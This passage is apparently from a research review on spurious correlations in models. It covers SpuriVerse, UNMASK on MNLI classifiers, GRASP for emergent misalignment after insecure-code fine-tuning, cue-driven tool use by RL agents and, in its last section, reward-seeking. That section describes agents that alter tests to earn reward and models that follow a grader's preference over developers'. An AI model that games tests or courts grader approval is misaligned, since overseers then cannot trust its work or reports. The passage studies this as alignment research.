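The fourth step is a weaker filter than it seems, because ten pictures are few enough for a case to pass by chance. If a model is right half the time with or without the cue, and its errors are independent, it will still score at least 30 points lower with the cue in 13% of tests. With three such models, at least one will do so in about 35% of tests. Since 124 of the 194 cases (64%) passed, chance is unlikely to explain most of them, but it may explain some.

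SpuriVerse also includes errors that have little to do with correlation. One category covers objects that look alike, such as a mannequin that a model mistakes for a person. In these cases the model fails to recognize the object, and ignoring a cue wouldn't fix the error.

Yang, Lee and colleagues look for a dominant correlation that is "not necessarily irrelevant but is not generally reliable". The umbrella fits this description. It may be the best available evidence of rain when the sky is outside the frame, much as sand is useful evidence of a camel when the animal is blurred.

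To train a model out of using such cues, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, on generated pictures with some of the cues and tested it on photographs with others. Accuracy on these misleading questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, so the model had learned something more general than a list of cues to avoid. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 14 points. Given both changes, the training raises overall accuracy only if more than about 24% of questions are misleading. In the original sources, reviewers confirmed a misleading cue in 194 of 55,911 questions, or 0.35%. The true share is higher, because the search covered only GPT-4o's errors, but it would have to be about 70 times the confirmed share to reach the threshold.

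An easier remedy is to warn the model. When the researchers told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16% to 42%, which is still only about what guessing would achieve. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points.

### Edits that leave the correct answer unchanged

A cue can be common in a dataset without affecting a particular model. In MNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, with an odds ratio of 2.86. *UNMASK* is designed to find which of these associations a text classifier uses. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern if a statistical test shows that it is associated with a label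 and the association recurs in a separate part of the data.

For each remaining pattern, a second model edits examples to remove it while preserving the meaning that matters for the task. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a third model checks that the correct label hasn't changed. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly, UNMASK counts the pattern as one the classifier exploits.

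On MNLI, this confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for the language model BERT (2018) and 6 for RoBERTa (2019). It confirmed none for classifiers of film reviews, and training those classifiers not to use the unconfirmed patterns didn't help. A purely statistical search would have flagged the same patterns for every classifier trained on the same data.

This is a stronger test than a drop in accuracy, because the edits keep the correct label the same. However, when several patterns occur in one example, the second model by default removes them together, so a fall in probability can't always be traced to a single pattern. The test covers only examples where such an edit is possible, so negation can pass in those examples and still be necessary in others. The test also relies on the third model to detect whether the correct label has changed, so that model's misunderstandings of the task can make the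 results wrong.

In its statistical stage, UNMASK can discard patterns that occur in too large a share of a label's examples, because they probably belong to the label's definition. That is reasonable for a word like "refund" in requests for refunds. But if the people who wrote the examples had put the same irrelevant phrase into nearly every example labelled "contradiction", the filter would discard that phrase too, because a very strong shortcut looks the same in the data as a defining feature.

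The counterfactual stage needs a clear correct label, which is harder to specify for open-ended answers, so the researchers ran only the discovery and statistical stages on RewardBench2, a collection of preferences for testing reward models. The results show which patterns go with preferred answers, but not which ones a reward model uses.

### "Spurious means surprising"

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a criterion that needs neither a list of cues nor edited examples. The paper studies fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a small dataset. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, every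 training example combines the task of writing insecure code with the persona of a malicious programmer, and the model learns both.

They assume that "spurious means surprising". A pretrained model already knows a good deal about code, so the task changes its weights only moderately. It has no reason to expect malice in every example, so the persona pushes the weights much harder, and always in the same direction. The strongest direction in the total change should then be the persona. If a is the average strength of the persona's push, m is the strength of the task's push, and the task consists of r about equally important subskills, the match between this direction and the persona is at least:

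1 − 2m / (a√r), minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows

A match of 1 is perfect. With 25 subskills and a large dataset, the match is at least 0.96 if the persona pushes ten times as hard as the task. The lower bound falls to 0.6 if the two push equally hard. If the task pushes five times as hard as the persona, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once to find this direction at each of many places in the network, then starts again from the original model. In the second round of fine-tuning, it removes the part of each update that lies along the direction found at that place. This preserves the original model's use of the direction and makes it hard for fine-tuning to increase that use. They argue that developers should remove the correlation rather than the underlying feature, because the model may need the feature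 for the task.

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers on other topics | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| | Insecure code on request | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers on other topics | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| | Adherence to the training style (0 to 5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial advice | Right-leaning answers on other topics | 47.3% | 39.7% |
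| | Substance of financial advice (0 to 5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The medical experiment supports the argument for keeping the feature. Deleting the direction from the model's internal activity during use cut misaligned answers to 0.3%, but adherence to the training style fell to 1.18. The financial experiment is less convincing. Before fine-tuning, the model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time and scored 1.69 for substance, so not fine-tuning it would have been better on both measures.

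Surprise and harm are different properties, and either can occur without the other. When Betley and colleagues presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the fine-tuned models did not become misaligned. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues cite this in support of their criterion, because a helpful teacher is a less surprising persona. Yet the choice of training data linked the teacher to the code as strongly as it had linked the malicious programmer to it. If a model has already learned from its pretraining text to associate nurses with women, a dataset that repeats the association will cause little surprise, so GRASP may miss it.

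A developer may also want to teach a surprising pattern. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a model to begin every summary with a list of allergies in an unusual format. That format is consistent across examples and unlike anything in pretraining, and the method uses these two properties to identify a spurious persona. The algorithm always finds a strongest direction and blocks learning along it, even if the assumptions don't hold. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction and using domain knowledge to judge whether to remove it. A person must still decide, but has only one candidate to consider instead of an open-ended list.

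### Agents that use tools for the wrong reason

An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web or running code, before it answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. Search helps with the factual questions, and a Python interpreter helps with the maths. In each run, the researchers added one cue to all the factual questions, then tested whether the same cue made the agent search when solving maths problems. The table shows how often the agent searched without the cue and with it:

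| Cue | Harder maths (DeepMath) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| A label resembling a web index number | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| A tag with the word "reference" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| An instruction to put the answer between tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

Accuracy can hide this behaviour. The index label caused 39 extra searches per 100 school maths problems but lowered accuracy only from 84.4% to 83.0%, because the agent could still solve the problems without using the search results.

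Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore define the shortcut by the decision to use a tool. Tool use is spurious if the cue makes the agent much more likely to choose the tool, but choosing it does not improve the chance of success on that problem. Because of the second condition, whether tool use is spurious depends on context. A tag with the word "reference" is a bad reason to search when adding two fractions, but it may be a good one when a user wants a source for a historical claim. The definition ignores the time and other resources a tool uses, so even a very slow search counts as legitimate if it slightly improves the chance of success.

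Similar cues on the maths problems, such as the header of a Python script, did not make agents run more code on factual questions than agents trained without the cues. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how much the agents learned on each task. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The cue's meaning also matters, because code-related cues on the factual questions raised searches by at most 3.5 points. The explanation based on competence is plausible, but with only two tools, one learned and one not, it is hard to separate competence from other differences between search and code.

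The effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. With the instruction about tags, the extra searches on harder maths fell from 21.7 to 11.7 points when only 80% of the training examples with the cue were search questions, and the effect disappeared at 70%. Each figure comes from a single training run of a fairly small model, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

To correct the behaviour, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The extra searches almost disappeared, and accuracy on maths did not fall. The judge only had to assess whether a competent model could solve the problem without the tool, so it did not need to be told the cue. But the published results for this penalty cover only maths, where searching is almost never useful, so they do not show whether the penalty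 would also discourage agents from searching when a factual answer needs checking.

### Stable cues that nobody wants a model to use

Most of these tests look for settings where a cue misleads the model. A cue can also be unwanted even though it predicts success in every training environment. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a program and rewarded if the program passes a set of tests. It can earn the reward by repairing the program or by altering the tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a reward-seeking motivation as one that "votes for actions that it believes will lead to high reward". This description is a way of predicting behaviour and does not imply that a network has a separate part for beliefs or motives.

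Reward-seeking passes the formal test for stability better than the intended behaviour does. Suppose an agent trains in three environments, and graders reward properly completed work at these rates:

| Environment | Reward when the work is done properly | Reward when the grader approves |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, checked against an answer key | 99% | 100% |
| Programming, checked by tests | 95% | 100% |
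| Advice, scored by a reward model | 80% | 100% |

The reward is defined as the grader's approval, so the relation between the two is the same in every environment. If the reward is used as the label, invariant causal prediction would keep the grader's approval as a feature and reject proper work as unstable. More environments of the same kind would not help, whereas in invariant risk minimization (IRM) each new environment can expose another unstable feature.

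In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a mathematical framework for how traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. They predict that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the intuition that training may favour widely applicable patterns because it reinforces them in more circumstances.

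Training in more environments can favor a general strategy over specialized skills, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose training consists of 1,000 episodes, split evenly among the environments, and each episode multiplies the weight of every strategy that would earn reward in it by 1.01. The general strategy works in every environment, while each specialized skill works in only one but starts with 1,000 times the general strategy's weight. With one environment, that ratio never changes. With two, each skill benefits from only 500 episodes and ends up with about 7 times the general strategy's weight. With ten, each skill benefits from only 100 episodes, and the general strategy ends up with about 8 times the weight of each skill.

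The calculation exaggerates the effect because real training reinforces only strategies that a model tries, so a very rare one may never be reinforced. The calculation applies equally to strategies that developers want, such as reading the instructions carefully. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI are trying to use this by applying reinforcement learning to traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, in realistic situations from health, science and education. They want to find out whether the traits carry over to other areas.

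Evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of one model from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment directly tests the prediction about variety, because both compared different amounts of training rather than more and less varied training.

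If the prediction is right, adding environments can make one kind of unwanted cue, such as the colour of a digit, less useful while making another, reward-seeking, more useful relative to specialized skills. The colour's relation to the label will differ in some environments, whereas the relation between reward-seeking and the reward is the same in all of them. Stability is therefore a reason to trust a feature only to the extent that the label records what people want.

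In Colored MNIST, one training environment with reversed colours is enough to show that colour is unreliable. To show that reward-seeking is unreliable, a developer needs cases where a wrong answer satisfies the usual grader, and must base the reward in those cases on the correct answer. Someone therefore has to find the grader's mistakes before training can penalize an agent for exploiting them.
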